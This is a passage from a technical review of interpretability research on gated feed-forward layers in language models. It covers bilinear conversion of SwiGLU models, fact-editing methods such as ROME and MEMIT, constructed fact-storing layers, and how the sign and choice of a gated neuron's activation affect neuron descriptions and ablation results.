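The first term is the even part, which is the same for x and −x, and the second is the odd part, which changes sign. GEGLU and ReGLU differ from SwiGLU only in the odd part, because the functions that multiply z in GELU and ReLU also have values at z and −z that sum to 1. The original sigmoid GLU has no bilinear part, since the difference between its activations on x and −x is the linear projection y. The identities do not hold when the layer has biases, as in gpt-oss, because changing the sign of x does not change the sign of a bias.

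One can therefore compute Q and its eigenvectors from the weights of an ordinary SwiGLU model, and they describe the even part of each layer exactly. But the model always uses the even and odd parts together. The table shows what share of the product z·y each part supplies at different gate projections.

| Gate projection z | Even part | Odd part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
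| −1 | 0.50 | −0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

The even part does not reflect whether the gate is open. The odd part cancels it when the gate is closed and doubles it when the gate is wide open. A neuron whose gate is nearly always closed on real text might therefore still contribute a large eigenvalue to Q, even though it rarely affects the layer's output. Reading keys from these eigenvectors would ignore the gate's selection of inputs, which is what made the gate a plausible key.

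How much this matters depends on the size of the gate projections. If they were independent of the linear projections and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the even part would account for about 70% of a neuron's mean squared activation. The share approaches 100% for much smaller gate projections and falls towards 50% for much larger ones. Real gate projections may not be centred on zero, and the cancellation is worse when most are negative. Trusting the eigenvectors of a SwiGLU model would first require measuring the share on real text, layer by layer, and nobody appears to have published such a measurement.

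A related approach is to fit the best quadratic approximation to a trained layer. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for this fit, including for gated layers, assuming Gaussian inputs. For a SwiGLU layer without biases and with inputs centred on zero, the quadratic terms of the best fit must equal the layer's even part, because the even part is already quadratic and the odd part can only add linear terms.

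Their experiments, however, used a plain ReLU network trained on MNIST. Quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs, but MNIST is a favourable case because a mixture of Gaussians describes its images unusually well. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well such approximations would fit SwiGLU layers in language models.

### Converting a pretrained model

Instead of approximating SwiGLU, one can train its odd part away. Swish has a more general version, z·σ(βz), where β is 1 in ordinary SwiGLU. Splitting an activation in the same way as before gives

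½·z·y + ½·z·y·tanh(βz/2)

Lowering β therefore shrinks the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. At β = 0 the odd part is zero, and the layer's output is half that of the bilinear layer with the original weights. Further training can then repair some of the damage caused by removing the odd part.

Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. The final loss was the same whether they set β to 0 at once or lowered it gradually. Because the extra training used a different mix of text from the pretraining, they also trained the unconverted model further as a control.

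| Model | Extra training | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | None | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

The fair comparison is with the control, the SwiGLU model that had extra training. The bilinear model was 0.156 behind the control after the same number of tokens and 0.060 behind after 500 million. The control had stopped improving by 105 million tokens, while the bilinear model was still improving at 500 million. A later run in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* lowered β over 120 million tokens, trained for another 280 million, and ended with a gap of about 0.05.

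The conversion takes less than 0.02% as many tokens as pretraining. Its success shows that a model of this size can do without the odd part after some retraining, but not that the original model made little use of it, because the model can develop substitutes during retraining. Pearce and colleagues warn that the process may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend using the bilinear version rather than treating it as a guide to the original. The eigenvectors explain that bilinear version, which is slightly worse and which someone would have to choose to deploy. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that their measure excludes most state-of-the-art architectures, but they think bilinear models would be worth having as test beds for interpretability even if nobody adopted them at scale.

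## The view that the whole hidden vector is the key

People who edit facts in a trained model by changing its weights also do without the single neuron, but they keep the layer in one piece and take the full list of its activations as the key. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, give the definition for SwiGLU layers. The key is the hidden vector

h = (a₁, …, aₘ), with aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

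and the value is what the down projection W makes of it:

FF(x) = Wh

The word "value" also changes meaning here, from one neuron's output vector (a column of W) to the layer's whole output.

### Why gating leaves the formula alone

Plain and gated layers both end with a multiplication by W. An editor who changes only W doesn't need to know how the activations were computed, so the same equations work for both kinds of layer. The editor also doesn't need to know which branch selects and which one adjusts, because the gate and the linear projection are both applied before the key is formed.

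The description fits any network that ends in a matrix multiplication, so it can hardly be wrong about gated layers, but it also explains little about them. In a model the size of OLMo-7B, the key is a list of 11,008 numbers, and the definition doesn't explain what any one of them detects.

Gating allows keys to have negative entries. ReLU activations are never negative, so two hidden vectors in a ReLU layer are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both. In a gated layer, two hidden vectors can use the same neurons and still be orthogonal, as (2, −1) and (1, 2) are. Orthogonal keys prevent the entries of a linear memory from interfering with each other, and a gated layer can have such keys even when they share neurons.

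### Writing a new value

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known editing methods, ROME and then MEMIT, which they developed on models with plain GELU layers. To change a fact about Spain, ROME runs the model on several texts that end in "Spain" and averages one layer's hidden vectors at that token to get the key k. Gradient descent then finds an output v* that would make the model give the new answer, with a penalty for disturbing its other predictions about Spain. The layer's current output for k is Wk, so the edit must add r = v* − Wk whenever the hidden vector is k.

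The simplest edit adds r kᵀ/(k·k) to W. Suppose a layer has two neurons and k is (2, −1). The edit adds 0.4r to the first neuron's output vector and −0.2r to the second's, so the new fact is stored across both neurons. An input with the hidden vector (1, 2) is unaffected, because that vector is orthogonal to k. But an input with the hidden vector (3, 1) has a dot product of 5 with k, equal to k·k, so its output changes by the full r.

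ROME limits this damage by taking into account which hidden vectors are common. Let C be the average of hhᵀ over a large sample of text. Among all the edits that add exactly r at k, the one that changes the layer's outputs least on that sample, in mean square, is

new W = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If (3, 1) is by far the most common hidden vector in the example, C⁻¹k points almost along (1, −3), which is orthogonal to (3, 1).

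| Hidden vector | Change after the simple edit | Change after an edit that protects (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), the edited key | r | r |
| (1, 2) | 0 | −r |
| (3, 1) | r | 0 |

The second edit spares (3, 1) but not (1, 2), and with two neurons, no edit spares both. A real layer has thousands of neurons, but there are also far more hidden vectors to spare.

For any other hidden vector h, the edit changes the output by r multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹h / kᵀC⁻¹k. So kᵀC⁻¹h measures how closely the query h matches the stored key k. Unlike the plain dot product, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's linear vector, because C⁻¹ cancels any rescaling.

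MEMIT inserts many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. It minimises a weighted sum of two errors, the distance from the new outputs and the disturbance to the old ones, so it may not produce the new outputs exactly. AlphaEdit, a later method, estimates the directions occupied by the hidden vectors of facts to be preserved, then removes the part of the edit that would act along those directions.

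### Editing a small gated layer

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, compared the three methods on a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote 16,384 books. They first trained a bilinear layer with 512 neurons and 256 input dimensions to store these facts, then froze it while they trained the rest of the model. Next, they assigned new authors to some of the books. As an alternative to editing, they replaced the layer with a new one trained on the complete revised list.

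| Method | New authors correct, 2% of facts edited | Other authors still correct | New authors correct, 10% edited | Other authors still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 0.9% | 83.4% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 64.3% | 99.0% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 89.6% | 98.1% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| Replacing the layer | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The formulas for ROME and MEMIT suggest why they fail in opposite ways. ROME makes edits one at a time and enforces each new output, so the side effects of hundreds of edits accumulate. MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones, and in this setting the old facts outweigh the new ones.

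Both may be limited by the layer's width. A layer with 512 neurons has at most 512 linearly independent hidden vectors. Ten percent of the facts is 1,638, so in general no change to W can produce the exact new output for each of them. Two percent is 328, which leaves at most 184 independent directions for protecting about 16,000 other facts. The model doesn't need exact outputs, because it only has to score the right author highest, but that is still few directions for so many facts. In a second experiment, with a constructed layer of 1,024 neurons, the best of the three editors reached a combined score of 0.85 at 10%, up from 0.55. This improvement would be expected if width were the limit, but the two layers also got their weights in different ways.

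Replacing the layer works much better, but it requires a complete list of what the layer stores, which nobody has for a pretrained language model. Garcia and colleagues also had to simplify the editors, for instance by leaving out the random text ROME puts before each prompt and its penalty for disturbing other predictions. A one-layer model with a single kind of fact is also a poor guide to success rates in Llama or Qwen, where later layers process the edited layer's output and the edited layer does much more than recall facts.

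### A lower limit on the cost of facts

Replacing the layer also shows that 512 neurons are enough for 16,384 facts, since the trained layer gave the right author for 99.98% of the books. To explain how so few neurons can store so many facts, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, build gated layers that hold a given list of facts, calculating the weights instead of training them. *MLPs are Hebbians*, which shares several authors with that paper, has the same goal but uses a different method.

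A fact in this work is a pair of vectors, one that enters the layer and one that stands for the answer. Both papers call the first vector the key, so their key is x, not the hidden vector. To avoid using "key" in another sense, we call the two vectors the input and the target here. A layer stores a fact if its output for the input has a larger dot product with the right target than with any other target.

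Counting gives a lower limit on the size of such a layer. A layer with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2 to the power bP different settings. If N inputs can each have any of V targets, there are V to the power N possible lists of facts. To be able to store any of them, the layer needs

bP ≥ N log₂V

For 16,384 inputs and as many possible targets, this is 14 bits per fact. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula.

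### Facts in the linear vectors

The construction of Dugan and colleagues has three steps.

1. **Shorten the targets.** For each target, find the output direction that best separates it from its rivals, and multiply that direction by a random matrix to get a short code of c numbers. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so c only has to grow with the logarithm of V.
2. **Encode the input.** Assign a group of neurons to each of the c numbers and choose their weights so that, for every stored input, the group's activations add up to the right number.
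3. **Decode.** Multiply the code by the transpose of the random matrix. The result is close enough to the chosen direction for the right target to win.

Adding up the groups and decoding are both linear, so a single down projection does both.

Gating matters in the second step. The gate vectors are random and stay fixed. For stored input xᵢ, a group of n neurons must then satisfy

s₁(xᵢ)(u₁·xᵢ) + … + sₙ(xᵢ)(uₙ·xᵢ) = the required number

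where sⱼ(xᵢ) is the output of neuron j's gate. Since the gate outputs are known, this is a linear equation in the linear vectors u₁ to uₙ, which have n·d entries in total. There are N equations, one for each fact, and for almost any set of inputs they have a solution once n·d is at least N. With 16,384 facts and 256 dimensions, 64 neurons per group are enough. If every gate output were 1, the sum would collapse to (u₁ + … + uₙ)·xᵢ, a single linear function with only d adjustable numbers, however many neurons there were. The gates make each neuron weight the inputs differently, which keeps the neurons' contributions from merging.

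For example, let the inputs be all three-dimensional vectors with one entry of 1, one of −1 and one of 0, and let the three gate vectors be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with ReLU. Only the neuron at the position of the 1 is then open. Suppose the layer should return 5 for (1, −1, 0) and −2 for (1, 0, −1). Both inputs open the first neuron, and the linear vector (0, −5, 2) gives the right answer for each. The gate selects the neuron, and the neuron's linear vector stores the output for each position of the −1, with its sign reversed. With d dimensions, d neurons can store d(d − 1) numbers in this way.

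Each number in the code takes about 2N parameters, half of them in the gate vectors, so a code of length c needs about 2cN. The required length depends on how crowded the targets are. Dugan and colleagues measure this with ρ, the smallest margin between a target and any other when every output direction is the best available and all lengths are normalised. The best direction can differ from the target's own. If the targets are (1, 0) and (2, 0), an output of (1, 0) has a larger dot product with the second target, while (−1, 0) correctly selects the first. The code length grows as log V / ρ², so halving ρ quadruples it. The theorem covers almost all inputs and any targets with ρ above zero, but it matches the counting limit, up to a constant factor, only if ρ doesn't shrink as the number of facts increases.

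### Facts in the output vectors

Garcia and colleagues use a bilinear layer and make both the gate vectors and the linear vectors random. To store a fact with input xᵢ and target tᵢ, they compute the hidden vector h(xᵢ) and add the outer product tᵢh(xᵢ)ᵀ to the down projection. This is the associative memory from Zhong and colleagues' account, with hidden vectors as its keys. For a new input z, the layer returns

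(h(x₁)·h(z)) t₁ + … + (h(x_N)·h(z)) t_N

With suitable scaling, h(x)·h(z) equals (x·z)² on average. Each branch contributes one factor of x·z, and the factors multiply because the two sets of random vectors are independent. Squaring makes weak matches weaker, reducing the typical match between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions from 0.016 to about 0.0002.

A layer of realistic size gets only part of this benefit, because with m neurons the approximation has an error of about 1/√m. For 11,008 neurons that is about 0.01, much larger than 0.0002. The greater advantage comes from the length of the hidden vector. For random inputs and targets, the smallest margin is at least

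1 − constant · √(N log N / (m·d))

so the layer can store a number of facts proportional to m·d/log N. An associative memory that worked directly on x, with no hidden layer, would manage about d²/log N. The improvement is a factor of m/d, or 2.7 for a layer with OLMo-7B's dimensions.

Here too the parameter count is within a constant factor of the counting limit, as long as N is below roughly d³/log N. When the vectors are not random, the parameter count increases by a factor that depends on how crowded the inputs and the targets are, and on whether inputs that are easy to confuse also have targets that are easy to confuse. This result assumes that the parameters are real numbers. With limited precision, the total number of bits grows by a further logarithmic factor.

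The two constructions put the facts in different places.

| Construction | Gate vectors | Linear vectors | Down projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues | Random | Contain the facts | Random, with no information about the facts |
| Garcia and colleagues, basic version | Random | Random | Contains the facts |
| Garcia and colleagues, fitted version | Fitted to the facts | Fitted to the facts | Fitted to the facts |

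Garcia and colleagues' basic layer exactly fits the idea that the down projection is the memory. In Dugan and colleagues' layer, the same down projection would work for any list of facts with the same inputs and targets, so the memory is in the linear vectors. An editor could still insert a fact into that layer by changing its down projection, W, because the editing formula works for any W. Successfully editing W is therefore not evidence that W held the fact before.

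Garcia and colleagues do prove that every feed-forward layer, gated or plain, can be written as an associative memory. Take N inputs, let yᵢ be the layer's own output for xᵢ, and let C be the average of h(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)ᵀ. If C is invertible, then for every z

FF(z) = (1/N) · sum over i of yᵢ · h(xᵢ)ᵀC⁻¹h(z)

The match is the same expression as in ROME. To prove the theorem, average yᵢh(xᵢ)ᵀ to get WC, then multiply by C⁻¹ to leave W. This works for any inputs whose hidden vectors span the whole space, so the same layer can be written as a memory of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences or of 20,000 random vectors, provided that both sets meet this condition. The theorem shows that a layer can always be written this way, but it doesn't show what the layer has stored.

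### Why one fact per neuron is wasteful

Both papers contrast their layers with a literal version of the key-value reading, in which each stored input has its own neuron. The neuron's input vector equals the stored input, and its output vector is the target. A threshold keeps the neuron inactive for every other stored input. This construction always works for inputs of equal norm and is easy to interpret, but it uses 2d parameters per fact to store log₂V bits.

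| Layer | Parameters, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Counting limit | N log V |
| One neuron per fact | N·d |
| Dugan and colleagues | N log V / ρ² |
| Garcia and colleagues, random vectors | N log N |

In the experiment with book authors, a layer with one neuron per fact would need 16,384 neurons and 512 parameters per fact. The trained layer had 24 parameters per fact and only 512 neurons, so at most 512 of the books could have had their own neuron.

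That rules out one neuron per fact in this layer, and such an arrangement is unlikely in any model that stores many more facts than it has neurons. Individual neurons could still have a meaning, since a neuron might respond to a group of related facts. Geva and colleagues made a weaker claim than one neuron per fact, since they allowed a key to have more than one pattern.

### Does training find these solutions?

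In Dugan and colleagues' experiments, trained and constructed layers responded alike to changes in the task. The required size grew with the number of facts in the same way for both, and ρ predicted the size needed for a fixed number of facts with an R² above 0.97 in both cases. This similarity is the main evidence against the objection that a construction only proves that some weights can do the job, while gradient descent may arrive at quite different ones.

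Similar scaling is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, though. The counting limit forces any method that stores facts efficiently to scale in about this way, and the two constructions both come close to that limit while storing the facts in different matrices. The constants also differ greatly. Dugan and colleagues' explicit layers needed about 20 times as many parameters as trained ones, and Garcia and colleagues' fitted version needed 6 to 10 times as many. When Dugan and colleagues kept the encoding and decoding steps but trained each of them, the ratio fell to about 4, so the overall plan may be closer to what training finds than the particular weights are.

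Gating seems to make little difference to capacity, since trained gated and plain layers needed almost the same number of parameters to be usable in a transformer. So although the gate is useful in the construction, trained models may not need one to store arbitrary facts.

Storing a fact in isolation is also easier than recalling it inside a model, where attention supplies only an approximate copy of the stored input. One trained layer identified every author correctly on its own, but the transformer that used it was only about 90% accurate. Garcia and colleagues find that recall becomes reliable only when the right target scores clearly higher than the others. To get a transformer to use these layers at all, Dugan and colleagues had to remove its residual connections and freeze parts of its attention layer, and both changes make it less like an ordinary language model.

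The test closest to a real model used activations from Qwen3-0.6B. Garcia and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of the model's middle feed-forward layer on Wikipedia text and stored up to 16,384 of these pairs in constructed layers. The number of parameters grew as N log N, as it had for random vectors, so the construction can handle the uneven geometry of real activations. Because the test didn't use Qwen's own weights, it doesn't show how Qwen stores anything. They acknowledge that their analysis covers constructed layers in single-layer transformers and name pretrained models as the next step.

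One way to take that step would be to retrain one matrix of a gated layer on revised facts while freezing the other two, and to repeat this for each matrix. If the down projection is the memory, retraining it should be enough to revise many facts with little effect on the others, and retraining the linear vectors should work less well. Similar results for both would suggest that the facts are spread over the whole layer, as in the fitted construction, and that changing only W edits only part of the memory.

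## Which number is a gated neuron's activation, and does its sign matter?

Researchers usually describe a neuron by collecting the texts on which its activation is highest, so they have to decide which number is its activation. In a plain layer, it is f(k·x). A gated neuron computes several numbers before it adds anything to the residual stream, and researchers have used different ones, so two studies of the same neuron can disagree about which texts activate it. Model-editing methods that treat the whole hidden vector as the key don't have to decide when a single neuron is active.

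### Five candidates

Kong et al. use the gate projection, g·x. In their study of negative inputs to the nonlinearity, they treat a neuron in a gated model as a row g of the gate matrix, and its output as the dot product of that row with the input x. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) also uses the gate vector to explain what activates a neuron. It splits this vector into directions that each match a small set of tokens.

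Another candidate is Swish(g·x), the gate's output. A 2024 method for finding neurons specific to one language reportedly counts a neuron as active when this number is above zero. Since Swish preserves the sign of its input, this test depends only on whether g·x is positive, and the linear projection u·x doesn't affect it. That projection is also a candidate. Jaiswal and colleagues assign it to each key as a coefficient, which the gate then reweights.

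Several recent studies define a gated neuron's activation as the product of its two branches. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) do this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does it for Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. The product best fits the term "activation" because it multiplies the output vector, just as f(k·x) does in a plain layer.

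One can also multiply the product by the length of the neuron's output vector, which gives the distance that the neuron moves the residual stream. This matters when comparing neurons, because doubling a neuron's linear vector and halving its output vector doubles the product without changing the distance or the layer's output. For a single neuron, the two numbers rank texts in the same order.

The table gives all five for the toy neuron, which has gate vector (1, 0), linear vector (0, 1) and output vector (1, 2), whose length is 2.24.

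| Number | (2, 3) | (2, −3) | (−0.5, 3) | (−0.5, −3) | (4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate projection | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Swish of gate projection | 1.76 | 1.76 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 3.93 |
| Linear projection | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 5.28 | −5.28 | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Product times output length | 11.82 | −11.82 | −1.27 | 1.27 | 1.76 |

Suppose the gate vector detects French text and the linear vector detects a plural subject. If "active" means "above zero", the gate projection is active on all French text and the linear projection on all text with a plural subject. The product is active on French text with a plural subject, but also on an input with gate and linear projections (−0.5, −3), which is neither French nor plural, because both factors are negative. The choice of number also changes which input ranks highest. The input (4, 0.2) has the highest gate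 projection, but the neuron adds only 15% as much there as on (2, 3).

Averaging widens the gap between the candidates. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* defines a neuron's activation for a string of text as the mean over its tokens. If the toy neuron's input is (2, 3) at one token and (2, −3) at the next, the mean gate projection is 2 but the mean product is zero, although the neuron has changed the residual stream strongly at both tokens.

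The choice can affect practical results. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) describes a method for detecting factual errors in a model's answers from the behaviour of its neurons. The method subtracts a reference quantity from each neuron's value, and the paper compares the gate, the linear projection and their product as references. For a Mistral model, the gate and the linear projection worked about equally well, and both were much better than the product. For a Qwen model the three were close, with the gate slightly ahead, and for a Llama model the linear projection was marginally better than the gate. These results show that a method tuned to one of these numbers may not work with another, but they don't show that the gate is the right activation in general, because they concern only what to subtract.

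### Which signs are conventions?

Three of the five candidates have an arbitrary sign: the linear projection, the product, and the product times the output vector's length. All three change sign under the symmetry described earlier, in which reversing a neuron's linear and output vectors together leaves the layer's output unchanged. The sign of such an activation is therefore a convention that can differ from one neuron to the next, and the trained weights give no reason to read a positive value as meaning that the pattern is present.

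The gate has no such freedom. For Swish,

Swish(−z) = Swish(z) − z

so reversing the gate vector changes the gate's output by more than its sign. On (2, 3), for example, it would change from 1.76 to −0.24, and no change of sign in the other two vectors could make up for that. An open gate is thus a fact about the neuron and the text. The exceptions are bilinear layers and Ge and colleagues' MemGLU, where reversing the input reverses the gate's output exactly. In those layers, the gate and linear vectors can also change sign together, which makes the gate's sign a convention too.

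The symmetry swaps "gate positive, linear positive" with "gate positive, linear negative", and "gate negative, linear negative" with "gate negative, linear positive". It preserves the gate's sign, the size of the product, the vector the neuron adds, and the cosine between the linear and output vectors, so findings about these quantities are comparable across neurons. But the percentage of a layer's activations that are positive is meaningful only once a rule fixes the signs.

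### Keeping only the positive values

Many methods keep only a neuron's highest activations, a practice carried over from ReLU, where activations can't be negative. In a gated model, this discards the neuron's negative activations, and which activations are negative depends on an arbitrary sign. Ye and colleagues' comparison of neurons with sparse autoencoders has the same problem because it counts only positive activations.

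Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce avoid it by treating the two sides separately. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. For each of the model's 458,752 neurons, they collected one set of examples with the most positive products and another with the most negative. For each set, a language model wrote candidate descriptions from 10 to 20 examples at a time. A second model then predicted the neuron's activations from each description, and the researchers kept the description that gave the most accurate predictions.

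One neuron's positive examples include the eastern Sierra and breweries on the East Coast. Its negative examples are Portland, Puget Sound and Kent, Washington, all in the Pacific Northwest. Someone who looked only at positive activations would conclude that this neuron detects the east. If training had produced the same neuron with the signs of its linear and output vectors flipped, they would conclude that it detects the west. Someone who looked at both sets of examples would see that the neuron distinguishes the two coasts and pushes the residual stream in opposite directions for them.

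Two sets are probably enough for the strongest activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots both projections for a neuron in Gemma 3 4B. The neuron's activations are mostly near zero, with long tails on both sides. The gate is open in both tails, while the linear projection is strongly positive in one and strongly negative in the other. This is expected, because a closed gate shrinks the linear projection to at most 28% of its size with Swish, or 17% with the GELU that Gemma models use.

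The sign also matters for methods that begin with the gate vector. Avrahamy and colleagues chose the gate vector over the linear vector because the gate's activation is "mostly positive", which simplifies the analysis. This holds for large gate outputs, which are always positive, but it can't mean that most gates are open at a given token. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) reports that between 62% and 83% of gates were closed, meaning that their projection was zero or negative, in ten gated models, including one of the two that Avrahamy and colleagues studied.

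To test whether a direction in the gate vector explains a neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write texts that match the direction's description and others that don't. They recorded the neuron's highest activation on each text and required the average to be higher for the matching texts. If that activation is the product of the gate's output and the linear projection, the test is biased against some correct descriptions. A direction might reliably open the gate on texts where the linear projection is negative. The neuron would then have large negative activations on the matching texts, and its highest activation could be lower than on the others. Comparing absolute values would avoid this.

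Using absolute values or examples of both signs still favours inputs that open the gate, because a closed gate rarely produces one of the largest activations. Choi and colleagues note that the behaviour they want to explain sometimes depends on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover.

### A neuron that promotes "again"

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to make such cases visible. They ran OLMo-7B on slightly over 20 million tokens from its training data, divided into 45,734 texts, and counted how often each sign combination occurred for every neuron. For each combination, they recorded the average and the 16 most extreme examples of four numbers: the gate projection, its Swish, the linear projection and the product. The dataset covers the whole model, but the website shows only a few neurons.

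Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer, shows what the extra columns are for. Its output vector closely matches the token "again". Its gate and linear vectors both point roughly the opposite way, so each projection tends to be negative when "again" is already a likely next token. The weights alone don't show whether the neuron should respond when "again" is plausible or implausible.

| Gate projection | Linear projection | Share of tokens | Most extreme activation | Effect on "again" | Examples |
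|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | About 15% with the third row | 3.48 | Promotes | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | Suppresses | Next token is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | See first row | Not in the top two | Suppresses | No clear pattern |
| Negative | Negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | Promotes | "Again" is plausible, as after "once" |

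The most common combination, an open gate with a negative linear projection, is unexpected. The gate and linear vectors have a cosine of about 0.72, so their projections should usually have the same sign. If inputs were spread evenly over all directions, this combination would occur only 12% of the time. It actually occurs 67.7% of the time, which suggests that the inputs to this layer share a component that pushes the gate projection up and the linear projection down. The cosine between two weight vectors is evidently a poor guide to how often their projections have the same sign on real text.

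The clearest examples are in the last row, where both projections are negative. When "again" is already somewhat likely, the gate projection is slightly below zero, so Swish returns a small negative number. The linear projection is also negative, so the product is positive and the neuron adds more of "again" to the residual stream. Since Swish is never below about −0.28, an activation of 1.58 requires a linear projection of −5.7 or lower. With ReLU in the gate, the activation would be zero.

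This reinforcement also has a limited range. If both projections become more negative in proportion, the activation grows until the gate projection reaches about −2.2 and then shrinks towards zero, because Swish approaches zero faster than the linear projection grows. So the neuron would strengthen a moderate expectation of "again" and leave a very strong one nearly unchanged. Gerstner and Schütze similarly describe the token in the examples as already weakly present before the last feed-forward layer.

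The second row also has a plausible explanation. "Again" resembles adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead", and the neuron may keep the model from predicting "again" where one of those fits better. The examples in the first row show no clear pattern. The strongest is the word "door" before "often", and the second strongest is the end of "volcanoes" before "body".

A list of the highest products would show only that first row. Gerstner and Schütze give two accounts of the neuron, and the one in their 2025 study reverses both the linear and output vectors, so the "meanwhile" cases have positive activations and the "again" cases have negative ones. With those signs, a list of the highest products would suggest a neuron for "meanwhile" and "instead". The "again" examples would not appear under either convention, since their activations are at most 1.58 in magnitude, well short of the extremes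 of 3.48 and −5.12.

Gerstner and Schütze did not test whether removing these small activations makes the model worse at predicting "again". The pattern in the texts is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on these activations, and it comes from one neuron that they selected for its readable output vector.

### Is Swish in effect a ReLU?

Researchers commonly used to assume that negative values of Swish and GELU never matter, which would let one ignore closed gates and treat both functions as smoother versions of ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze quote a 2023 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, who call GELU "essentially the same activation as a ReLU" but say they would welcome counterexamples.

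The difference between the functions is easy to write down:

max(0, z) − Swish(z) = |z| · σ(−|z|)

The difference between ReLU and SiLU is the same for z and −z. It reaches its maximum of 0.28 at z = ±1.28 and approaches zero for large values of either sign. For GELU, Φ replaces σ and the maximum is 0.17. A gated layer multiplies this difference by the linear projection, so we can't tell from these numbers alone whether it is negligible.

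Kong et al. tested it by changing the function in trained models. They looked for neurons whose gate projections have an unusual distribution over real text. For each neuron, they rescaled the projections to mean 0 and variance 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance to a normal distribution, which is roughly how far the values would have to move to become normally distributed. Neurons with a large distance tend to give very different projections for similar inputs, and their distributions depart from the normal curve mainly on the negative side.

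They took the top 1% of these neurons in every layer and replaced each negative gate projection with zero. Since Swish(0) is 0, this sets the neuron's activation to zero when its gate projection is negative and leaves it unchanged otherwise. As one control, they did the same to a random 1% of neurons. As another, they did it to the neurons with the most normal distributions, adding more until perplexity rose as much as it had with the top 1%. They needed 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B to match that increase.

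The table gives their results on two grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE. Each test consists of pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Test | Unmodified | Top 1% silenced when closed | Control with equal perplexity | Random 1% |
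|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, the intervention nearly destroyed performance on TSE, which covers subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. The loss on BLiMP was much smaller. In Llama, the extra errors in predicting text were concentrated on determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, not on nouns and verbs.

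The evidence that these neurons are specific to grammar is weaker for Qwen3. On eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the control lowered Llama's scores by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the main intervention. In Qwen3, each intervention did more damage on four of the eight benchmarks, and the average scores were almost equal, at 72.9% with the main intervention and 73.2% with the control. But the negative values clearly matter in all three models, whether or not grammar is their main function.

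In the same neurons, replacing Swish with ReLU on the positive side only had very little effect. Removing the negative side from the top 2% doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, even though, by the formula above, the first edit changes the function by the same amount at z as the second does at −z. Either the inputs to Swish must therefore be moderately negative more often than moderately positive, or the negative values must have more effect on the model's predictions. Removing the positive side did even more damage, which fits the usual view that open gates carry most of the information.

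Kong et al. also reversed the sign of the gate's output whenever it was negative. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. They take this as evidence that the sign itself matters, since the size of the output stays the same. The comparison with removal isn't quite fair, because reversal moves the output twice as far. On (−0.5, 3), removing the toy neuron's negative gate output changes its activation from −0.57 to 0, while reversing it changes the activation to 0.57. Some extra damage was therefore inevitable, but the increase seems too large for that alone to explain.

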